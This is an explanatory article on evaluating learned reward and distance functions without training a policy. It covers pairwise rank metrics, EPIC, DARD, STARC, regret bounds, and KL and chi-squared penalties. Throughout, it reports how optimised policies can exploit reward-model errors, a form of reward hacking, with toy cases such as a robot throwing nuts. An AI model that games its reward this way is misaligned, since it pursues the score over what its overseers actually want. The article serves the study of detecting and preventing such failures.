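# Testing learned reward and distance functions without training a policy

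## What a learned scoring function is and why to test it on its own

A learned scoring function is a model, fitted to data, that assigns a number to a situation, a recorded attempt at a task, or a written answer. Engineers build them because people can often recognise good work that they could not describe in code. A training algorithm or a planner then looks for behaviour that improves the score, so a mistake in the function becomes a mistake in the goal. A static test checks the function on fixed data beforehand, without training anything on its scores.

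*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) examines scoring functions for robots using tasks such as one in which a robot arm pours nuts from a red cup onto a plate. In this task, the state is the arrangement of arm, cup, nuts and plate at a given moment. The policy is the rule that picks the next action based on the state, usually by giving each possible action a probability. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. A reward function gives each step a number, higher for better, and training pushes the policy towards trajectories with a high total. When nobody can write that function down, a learned reward function (or reward model) is used instead.

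A learned distance function estimates how far a state is from the goal, so a lower output is better. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) trains one on 220,847 short clips of people handling objects. The model learns to predict the number of time steps between any moment in a clip and any later frame of the same clip. Given the robot's current view and a picture of the finished task, it outputs a rough count of the steps a competent person would need, and the negative of that count (less a small correction) serves as the reward. Newer robot systems use the same idea. For example, the value function in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) predicts the negative of the number of steps left until success, or a large negative number for attempts that fail.

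For a language-model example, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two passable poems. The prompt is the state here, the whole poem counts as one action, and the language model is the policy. The reward model reads prompt and poem together and returns a single number. It learns from pairs in which a person has picked the better text, usually by fitting

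$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Only the difference enters the formula. Add 100 to every score and no prediction changes, so the absolute level of such a score means nothing.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes how reward models are used throughout language model training, from filtering data to reinforcement learning. Two common techniques are the KL penalty and best-of-N. A *KL penalty* subtracts from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the policy it started as. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, a policy that maximises the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Best-of-N* draws N candidate answers from the policy, without changing it, and keeps the one with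 the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that one of the candidates is good, but also that the top-scoring one was chosen because of an error in the scoring function.

### The rollout method and its two errors

The usual way to judge a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and look at how the policy behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. It is appealing because people ultimately care about behaviour, but trying out a half-trained policy in the real setting can be expensive or dangerous. This is true of the pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving studied in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026).

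Training a policy to test a reward function can also make a good reward function look bad. Suppose the learned reward for pouring is right, but the training algorithm never finds the wrist motion that empties the cup. The robot fails, and the evaluator wrongly blames the reward. Gleave and colleagues call this a false negative. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) similarly argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that when a rollout goes badly, it is often unclear whether the reward or the training was at fault.

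The false positive is worse because the policy's behavior looks correct. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, and its user prefers A to B and B to C. That ranking could be written as rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The learned reward swaps the last two, giving 3 to A, 1 to B and 2 to C. A policy trained on either reward goes to A, so watching it for longer in that environment will never reveal the swap. If A becomes unreachable, the learned reward leads the agent to C, the state its user likes least, even though B is available. A rollout shows only the reachable state that the learned reward ranks highest. Scoring B and C directly would have exposed the flaw in two evaluations, without any training.

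Making the agent's moves less reliable can also expose such a flaw, just as blocking a state can. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions on a three-by-three grid that share the same best route when every move goes where the agent intends. If the floor is slippery, the best policies differ. Under one of the reward functions, the best policy now detours along the top row, taking a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cell with a penalty of 4.

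Michaud and colleagues found a case that, unlike those two, nobody had designed. Their agent moves through a small grid and earns 1 for covering a goal block. The reward function they trained closely matched the true reward on transitions from that environment, but it had apparently learned to output 1 unless a goal block is visible. (An agent standing on the block hides it, so the two rules usually agree.) Policies trained on this function earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the real one, even in a version of the grid with a second goal block. But the researchers noted that if the grid contained an object that removes every goal block, an agent maximizing the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero.

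Static tests can catch such faults because the tester chooses the inputs, including ones that a well-behaved policy would never visit. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a distance between reward functions that needs no policy training, for this purpose. But static tests also have limits. Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, has predictive power only for the transitions it covers. A static test can also raise false alarms. For example, the odd rule in Michaud and colleagues' grid would fail a direct comparison, but it did no harm in either version they trained on. And a reward function that looks reasonable on recorded data may still fail when someone trains a new policy on it.

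### Measuring agreement on five states

Suppose five attempts at pouring the nuts end in five different states. The table shows each state's true score and the scores it gets from three invented functions. "Stretched" scores the best outcome too high, "Spill-blind" scores states with spilled nuts too high, and "Flat" gives all five states nearly the same score.

| How the attempt ended | True score | Stretched | Spill-blind | Flat |
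| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuts scattered over the table | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Cup never touched | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Cup held over the plate, nothing poured | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Most of the nuts on the plate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.9 |
| All of the nuts on the plate | 4 | 20 | 4 | 1.8 |

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the better state gets the better score. Five states make ten pairs. Spill-blind wrongly ranks the spill above the untouched cup and the held cup, so it gets eight of the ten pairs right, an accuracy of 0.8.

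*Kendall's tau* takes the pairs in the right order, subtracts those in the wrong order and divides by the total, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Without ties it is just twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. A tau of 0 is therefore coin-flipping, and 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in order, the reading that *Rewarding DINO* (2026) also offers. (With ties there are several versions, tau-a and tau-b among them, and they can give different numbers on the same data.)

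*Spearman correlation* compares ranks instead of scores. For $n$ states without ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a state's learned and true ranks. Spill-blind ranks the spill two places too high and two other states one place too low, so the squared differences sum to 6 and the correlation is 0.7. *Pearson correlation* uses the raw scores and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. *Mean squared error* is the average squared difference between learned and true scores.

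*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Here, the last two rows count as successes and the rest as failures.

| Measure | Stretched | Spill-blind | Flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.0 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.80 | 0.71 | −1.0 |
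| Mean squared error | 51.2 | 1.25 | 2.42 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Stretched has by far the largest squared error, but it puts every pair in the right order. Flat has about a twentieth of that error because its scores stay near the average and so are never far from the true values, yet it gets every pair backwards. An agent choosing among the five end states would pick the best one under Stretched, but under Flat it would pick the worst and throw the nuts across the table.

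When actions have uncertain outcomes, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the robot can either pour carefully and be sure of a 3, or pour fast, with even odds of a 4 or a 0. The careful pour is better by the true scores, 3 against an average of 2, but under Stretched the fast pour averages 10 and wins easily. Of the measures that ignore units, only Pearson correlation is at all sensitive to the sizes of the gaps.

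Spill-blind has a perfect AUROC because AUROC only compares successes with failures, and both of the pairs Spill-blind gets wrong are pairs of failures. Yet a policy that has not learned to pour would get more reward for spilling the nuts than for leaving the cup alone. Some researchers report several measures for this sort of reason. *TOPReward* (2026), for example, gives two rank measures along with Pearson correlation and an average size of error.

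The rank measures also depend on which pairs are compared. The model in *Rewarding DINO* had a much lower tau on random trajectories than on expert ones, because the true rewards in random trajectories stay low and close together, and small differences are hard to rank. The rank measures also don't distinguish a bad state scored too high from a good state scored too low. *FOUNDER* (2025) argues that the first mistake is far more serious when training a policy, so it prioritizes precision (the share of approved behaviour that is good) over recall (the share of good behaviour that is approved).

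### Where the true scores come from

All of these measures need true scores (the ground truth), which are often the weakest part of the test.

A learned reward function can be tested most directly against a reward function that is already known. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take 500 trajectories, collected at various stages of training a policy on the known reward, rank them by the known and the learned reward, and report Kendall's tau between the two rankings. But as Michaud and colleagues say, people need reward learning precisely where nobody can write down the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore treats the true reward as unobserved and assumes that only comparisons are available. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the problem by using a large reward model as the "gold" standard and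 having it label 100,000 comparisons in place of people. That makes the experiment affordable, but a learned function can then score perfectly by reproducing the gold model's errors.

In a simulator, code can read every object's position and compute a reward by formula. *Rewarding DINO* checks its image-based scores against such rewards. The formula rewards are exact and easy to repeat, but they leave out whatever the programmer did not think to include, such as whether a grip would have cracked a real cup.

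Tian and colleagues rank robot runs within each task using human evaluators' scores from 0 to 100. Against that ranking, three current reward models reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77 on picking and placing objects, but only 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use, where random guessing would get 0.5. A ranking doesn't show how much better one run was than another, and some questions may have no right answer, such as which of Lambert's two goldfish poems is better. Preferences can also track the wrong quality. Lambert notes that preference data may overweight supportiveness relative to accuracy.

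Time order is the easiest ground truth to obtain because it needs no manual annotation. In a successful demonstration, later frames should be closer to the goal, so frame $t$ of $T$ gets a progress label of $t/T$. *Value-order correlation* (VOC) is the correlation between the predicted scores and the order of the frames. Tian and colleagues describe a rank correlation, while *FLORA* (2026) computes a Pearson correlation, so VOC figures from different papers may not be comparable. Under *FLORA*'s definition, scores that grow linearly with time get the full 100, so a function could get a perfect VOC without using the content of the video.

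A test based on time order ignores how the robot did the task. Tian and colleagues filmed a robot that was supposed to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models kept raising their scores through the collision, and such a test would reward them for it. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that failed attempts are harder still, because progress goes up and down and $t/T$ no longer measures it. Successful recordings also need care, because Liang and colleagues found that some operators kept recording after the task was done. They sampled ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task ended.

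Demonstrators also work at different speeds, so the absolute number of time steps is unreliable. Alakuijala and colleagues rely on the order of the counts instead, because it stays the same even if one arm moves at half the speed of another and every count doubles.

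## Mathematical distances between reward functions and what they guarantee

A tester who knows the true reward can compute it and the learned reward on the same transitions (each a state, an action and the state that follows) and measure the difference. But as Stretched and Flat showed, a large difference can leave the ranking of policies intact and a small one can reverse it. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that multiplying every reward by a positive constant can make the squared difference arbitrarily large without changing how policies rank. They also point out that shrinking a reward function towards zero brings it arbitrarily close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

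### Potential shaping

Rescaling is easy to spot. *Potential shaping* is a less obvious change that does no harm either. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step it lies in the future.

Suppose the pouring task takes two steps, with a discount of 1. The robot carries the cup to the plate for a reward of 0, then pours for a reward of 1. Let the potential be 0 at the start, 5 with the cup over the plate, and 0 once the nuts are on the plate.

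| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry the cup to the plate | 0 | 5 − 0 | 5 |
| Pour | 1 | 0 − 5 | −4 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A tester who ranked single steps would find them in reverse order, with a correlation of −1, and might conclude that the learned reward penalizes pouring. But the total is still 1, because the robot loses the extra 5 when it leaves the middle state. A reward function fitted to comparisons of whole trajectories can easily pick up a term like this, since only the totals affect the fit.

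The change is harmless only if the robot gives the 5 back. If the episode could end with the cup over the plate, the robot would keep the 5, and stopping there would earn more than pouring. So either every possible ending must have the same potential, or the run must go on forever with a discount below 1. Gleave and colleagues assume the second. A robot that waits over the plate then loses $5(1-\gamma)$ at every step, and the discounted sum of those losses cancels what it gained by getting there.

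Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions *equivalent* if one turns into the other through positive rescaling and potential shaping:

$$R_B = \lambda R_A + F_\Phi, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $F_\Phi$ is the shaping term for some potential $\Phi$. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the starting state and however actions move the agent around. No other added term is safe in this way. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that for any term that is not potential shaping, some reward and some environment exist in which adding it changes the optimal policies completely. (Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is safe because it is itself a case of shaping, with the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$ everywhere.)

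### How EPIC removes the shaping

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, first strips the shaping from both reward functions and then correlates what is left. The stripped version, or *canonical form*, is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the tester chooses. The formula takes the reward for the step, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state and a constant. This works because a potential of 5 on a state lowers every reward for leaving that state by 5, so the average falls by 5 too and can be used to cancel the shaping.

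The pouring example shows the cancellation. Let the original reward be 1 for any move that ends with the nuts on the plate and 0 for every other move, and give the three states equal weight. In the shaped version, the average reward for leaving a state (staying put counts as a move) is 2 for the start, −3 for the middle and 2 for the finish, and the overall average is 1/3. The canonical rewards for the two steps are then

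$$5 + (-3) - 2 - \tfrac13 = -\tfrac13 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -4 + 2 - (-3) - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23.$$

The original reward gives the same two numbers. Its average for leaving any state is 1/3, so canonicalising subtracts 1/3 from the 0 and the 1. Canonicalising likewise only subtracts a constant from any reward that depends only on the state reached. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) therefore skips this step and scores reward predictors with a function of plain correlation. Skipping it is safe only if neither function contains shaping, since plain correlation would have given the shaped pouring reward the worst possible score.

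EPIC's second step turns the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at about 0.71 and exact opposites at 1. The tester computes the correlation over a *coverage distribution*, a chosen mix of transitions, such as those recorded from a robot moving at random. On the slippery three-by-three grid described earlier, the two reward functions with the same best route on firm ground are 0.27 apart. Another pair on the same grid looks quite different but is equivalent, so its EPIC distance is 0.

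The distance obeys the triangle inequality, which helps when querying the true reward takes a lot of time or money. A benchmark's builders can construct, once, a stand-in that lies within some small distance of the true reward. A learned reward's distance from the stand-in then differs from its distance from the true reward by at most that amount.

### The regret bound

Suppose someone cares about $R_A$ but deploys a policy that is optimal for $R_B$. The *regret* is the $R_A$-return this policy gives up compared with the best policy for $R_A$. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

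$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true rewards. The constant $K$ measures how badly the coverage distribution underrepresents the transitions that the optimal policies make. For every transition, $K$ times its share of the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time step. If an optimal policy makes a transition with probability 0.1 at some step and that transition has probability 0.001 in the test data, $K$ is at least 100. If the transition never appears in the test data, no $K$ is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

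Unlike a rollout, the bound applies to environments nobody has tried, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions that occur there. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret.

For distances measured in practice, though, the bound is usually too loose to be informative. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount of 0.99, $K$ can reach 40,000 if coverage is spread evenly over all combinations of state, action and next state. A distance of 0.001, which would be an excellent result, then gives a regret bound of 64,000 times $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$, but no policy on this grid can collect a total discounted reward above 100. Leaving out impossible moves lowers $K$ to about 400, which tightens the bound but not enough to make it useful. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to trust that smaller distances indicate better reward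 functions than as a way to certify a particular one.

Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance between reward functions can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. For example, if the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, and rewards depend only on the states, then all policies earn the same and regret is zero however wrong the reward function is. A large distance therefore indicates possible regret in some environment, but perhaps not in the one being studied.

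### EPIC in experiments

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives. Many researchers would first try one of these, the correlation of total returns over whole episodes. On a task in which a point accelerates along a line towards the origin, EPIC put equivalent rewards less than 0.001 apart, while the return correlation put one equivalent pair 0.56 apart. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each episode's return, and because the episodes started in different places, the amount subtracted varied and weakened the correlation. The other alternative searches for the closest equivalent reward. It took 31 hours to compute the distances for this task, compared with under two hours for EPIC, and put an equivalent pair 0.58 apart.

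The more important test was whether the distance predicts how much reward a trained policy gets. The task was to move a point through a maze, around a wall, to a goal. The researchers learned reward functions in four ways, measured their distance to the true reward, and trained new policies on each, first in the same maze and then in one with the wall moved. A policy from the first maze would run straight into the second wall. AIRL, in the table, is a method that learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy alongside it. "Mirage" is a deliberately misleading reward function that the researchers built by hand. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

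| Reward function | EPIC, random data | EPIC, expert data | EPIC, mixed data | Return, same maze | Return, moved wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
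| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and the separation holds in the new maze. This is a success, but the test was easy because it included only four learned functions, in two well-separated groups. Within the good pair, the reward with the larger distance produced the better policy in the new maze, but the two distances are close, as are the two policies' results, so this may be noise.

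The AIRL rows also show why it was worth testing the rewards separately. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on those rewards score −27 or worse. Anyone who looked only at the original policies would have approved the rewards.

The most instructive row is Mirage, which looks better than any of the learned rewards on random data and is indistinguishable from the true reward on expert data. This happens because only the mixture of random and expert driving reaches the remote spot. A tester could not have learned from the distance alone that the random and expert data sets were inadequate.

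*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a larger comparison, with much less favourable results. It studies systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. Its appendix gives the EPIC distance between the best reward of each round and the environment's own reward, for four such systems on ten robot-arm tasks and four simpler control tasks. On the arm tasks, the distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, against 0.65 for random rewards, so the written rewards were far from arbitrary. Yet the rank correlation between distance and the policy's benchmark score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, whereas it would have been strongly negative if distance were a useful predictor of the score.

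Three things probably contributed. The transitions all came from a competent policy, and the same kind of narrow coverage made Mirage look perfect. The candidates were all fairly close to the reference, and ranking good rewards is harder than telling good from terrible. The regret bound concerns optimal policies, but these policies trained for a limited number of steps, so a reward that was easier to learn from could produce a better policy even if it was further from the reference.

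### DARD and the problem of impossible transitions

Canonicalising the shaped pouring reward required its value for moving directly from the finish to the start, a step the robot may be unable to make. EPIC needs such values because it samples the two states of a transition independently. A reward written as a formula can be evaluated on impossible transitions without difficulty, but a learned reward function was never trained on them, so its output there may be almost anything.

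Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore introduced DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It uses a model of how the environment responds to actions:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

The formula looks almost the same as EPIC's, but $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still pair two states that no single action connects, but they are near each other, so the learned function's training data usually includes something similar.

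Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. One of their reward functions, "Feasible only", gives the correct reward for every possible transition and noise for impossible ones. The distances below use data from random actions.

| Reward function | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
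| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible only | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC puts "Feasible only" almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward, though policies trained on it do as well as any. In Reacher, EPIC also ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD gets the order right in both environments. When Wulfe and colleagues retrained the label-based model on randomly paired states, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell from 0.690 to 0.014, which is good evidence that the impossible transitions had made it so high.

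The failure is this large partly because the researchers chose input features for Bouncing Balls that would be sensitive to teleporting. DARD values also give little indication of how much worse a reward is. In Reacher, an increase in DARD from 0.050 to 0.064 corresponds to a drop in return from 82 to 33.

Another result in Bouncing Balls is relevant to EPIC's poor performance on rewards written by language models. Policies trained on the true reward earned 9.6, while policies trained on a shaped version of it earned 12.0. Both distances correctly put those two rewards at 0 from each other, because their optimal policies are identical. But the shaped reward guides the learner more often, and a distance designed to ignore shaping cannot predict the difference in results.

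DARD gains its accuracy by using a model of the environment's transitions, which EPIC doesn't need. That model becomes wrong if a wall moves or the floor becomes slippery. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes very small time steps and earns the negative of its distance to the goal. Subtracting the neighbours' rewards then leaves mostly noise. Many learned distance functions for robots produce such nearly equal rewards.

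Both measures become less reliable when the recorded data cover few of the possible transitions. On a ten-by-ten grid, an agent that can only move to adjacent cells can make fewer than 400 different transitions, out of the tens of thousands that EPIC averages over. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows the effect with eight states and rewards that differ only by random shaping. With every transition available, the canonical reward for a given step was the same under each shaping, as it should be. With a third of the transitions missing, it varied with a standard deviation of 2.8, and with 77% missing, 7.4, although the reward before shaping was just 1. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds averages over states that do appear in the data. It was more stable in this test and also has a regret bound. A tester can query a learned function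 on any transition, so in practice missing transitions matter most when the true reward exists only as labels on recorded steps.

### STARC and the two-sided guarantee

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, set out to find a distance that is small exactly when it is safe to optimise one reward in place of another. They define a family of distances, each computed in three steps.

1. *Canonicalise*: remove shaping, along with any difference that averages out over an action's possible outcomes. If a fast pour succeeds half the time, a reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure is the same to a policy as a reward of 2 either way.
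2. *Normalise*: divide by the size of the result, so that rescaling has no effect.
3. *Measure*: take the distance between the two results.

For the first step, they suggest a formula that uses the value function $V^\pi$, the expected future reward from each state under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

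Potential shaping lowers each state's value by exactly that state's potential, so the shaping cancels here too. EPIC removes the potential using the average reward one step ahead, while this formula uses all expected future reward.

The resulting distance is zero if and only if two rewards rank all policies the same way, which is a stronger condition than having the same best policies. Skalse and colleagues then prove three results for finite sets of states and actions.

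- *Soundness.* Suppose training moves from one policy to another that the learned reward prefers. The loss in true reward is at most a constant times the distance, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies. Neither policy has to be optimal, which matters because trained policies rarely are.
- *Completeness.* If the distance is large, then some such move really does cause a proportionally large loss.
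- *Uniqueness.* Any other distance with both properties stays within constant factors of every STARC distance, so there is little room for a fundamentally better one.

Completeness is consistent with the argument that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because each STARC distance is defined for one particular environment. In an environment where the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, all rewards that depend only on states canonicalise to zero, so the STARC distance between any two of them is correctly 0.

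By these standards, EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Suppose the only real choice is between pouring, worth 0.01, and spilling, worth 0, but the reward function also gives values in the hundreds to transitions that can never happen. A second reward function gives those transitions the same values but prefers spilling. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible transitions, the two functions are almost perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance between them is near 0. Yet optimizing the second function leads to spilling, which loses the entire 0.01 available under the first. Gleave and colleagues' bound on the loss still holds, but only because it scales with the size of the rewards, which is in the hundreds. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with what a policy could actually earn.

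A related objection to DARD uses an environment with three states that follow one another in a loop whatever the agent does. Two reward functions that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones can have a positive DARD distance, even though every policy earns zero return under both. Wulfe and colleagues also give no regret bound for DARD.

STARC has a clear but moderate advantage in experiments. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version that normalises and measures in the same way. The details of the normalisation and measurement steps mattered more than the choice among the three. With a different pair of norms, the EPIC canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052.

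The distance is harder to compute in larger environments. In Reacher, the researchers had to estimate it from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, they estimated the distance from the true reward as 0.90 for a shaped copy, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. This order is correct, but the exact distance to the shaped copy is 0. Such an estimate can rank candidates, but it cannot show that any of them is close enough to be safe, which was the point of the theorem. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that computing value functions can take as much work as some methods of training a policy, which is the work that comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid.

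### Small average error, large regret

Many evaluations report only the learned function's average error, or its correlation with the true function, on held-out data. As Skalse and colleagues point out, such a result applies only to the distribution the data came from, and optimising the reward changes that distribution.

A learned reward can have a small average error on recorded data and still lead to the worst possible policy. For example, a robot with a cup of nuts can pour, wait or throw, with true rewards of 3, 1 and 0. In the recorded data, it pours 49.9% of the time, waits 50% and throws 0.1%. The learned reward is correct for pouring and waiting but assigns 5 to throwing. Its average error is 0.005 and its correlation with the true reward is 0.99. The policy that maximises it throws the nuts every time and earns 0, while the recorded behaviour earns about 2. If throws were ten times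 rarer, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the policy would still earn 0. So without some condition on the data, no average error above zero is small enough to rule out this outcome.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover every action. If every action makes up at least a share $p$ of the data and the average error is $E$, the error on any single action is at most $E/p$, and the chosen action is at most $2E/p$ worse than the best one. When $p$ is 10%, an average error of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1. If throws make up only 0.1% of the data, the limit is 10, which is more than the largest possible loss. (EPIC's $K$ plays the same role in tasks with many steps.) A language model has so many possible answers that $p$ is practically zero.

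A KL penalty helps by keeping the policy near the one that produced the data. If $\pi_0$ is that policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the robot throws 1.3% of the time and earns 2.7, an improvement on 2. With $\beta = 0.2$, it throws 98% of the time and earns 0.07. Even $\beta = 1$ is not always safe. If the learned reward for throwing were 12, the average error would still be only 0.012, but the robot would throw more than nine times out of ten, because the exponential can make an overrated action likely even if it was rare under $\pi_0$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses policies of this form and, for the same reason, judges a learned reward by what the resulting policy earns, since a large error on a rare action can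 have little effect on the prediction error over the original data.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show that a different penalty does give a guarantee. They start from a base policy and a proxy reward, which is any stand-in for the true reward. They assume that the two rewards have correlation $r > 0$ on the states and actions that the base policy visits. In their traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

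The guarantee rests on a short argument. Standardise both rewards on the base policy's data. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Optimisation can push up the true reward, the remainder, or both. How far it can push the remainder depends on how far the policy moves, as measured by the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$: square each new probability, divide by the old one, add these up and subtract 1. The remainder's average cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

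$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

with both gains in standard deviations. For the nut-throwing robot, always throwing raises the proxy by 3.0, but the penalty is 5.0. Always pouring raises it by 1.0 with a penalty of only 0.2, so an agent that maximises the difference pours. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how rare an action was, and comes to just 6.9 for always throwing. Chi-squared grows in direct proportion to the rarity and comes to 999.

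The required strength of the penalty depends on $r$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes an objective that weights the penalty by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation. A static test that reports $r$ can therefore help determine how tightly to constrain the policy. But measuring $r$ requires the true reward, and the guarantee covers only improvement over the base policy, which may be far worse than the best policy.

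Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and language model training. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when they optimised the proxy without a penalty. They apply the penalty to the states a policy visits as well as to its actions, because a small change in actions can lead to entirely new states. The chi-squared penalty was less sensitive than KL to the chosen strength and often gave a higher true reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also proposes chi-squared for learning from preference data, with regret bounds that depend on coverage.

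*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates two sources of error: users sending different prompts and the model giving different answers. Even a strong penalty on the policy, which keeps answers close to the old ones, does not reduce the error from new prompts. The paper also shows that clipping extreme values in the KL penalty introduces a bias that more data does not remove.

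### What a tester needs to use them

EPIC, DARD and STARC all compare a learned reward with a reference reward that someone has to supply. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends such distances for data sets that contain true rewards, which mostly come from simulators and benchmarks. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance between the rewards of vision-language models and the known reward in four environments. The pouring robot in a real kitchen has no reference reward. Its operators may also lack a good transition model for DARD, or recordings of the unusual states that would lower $K$.

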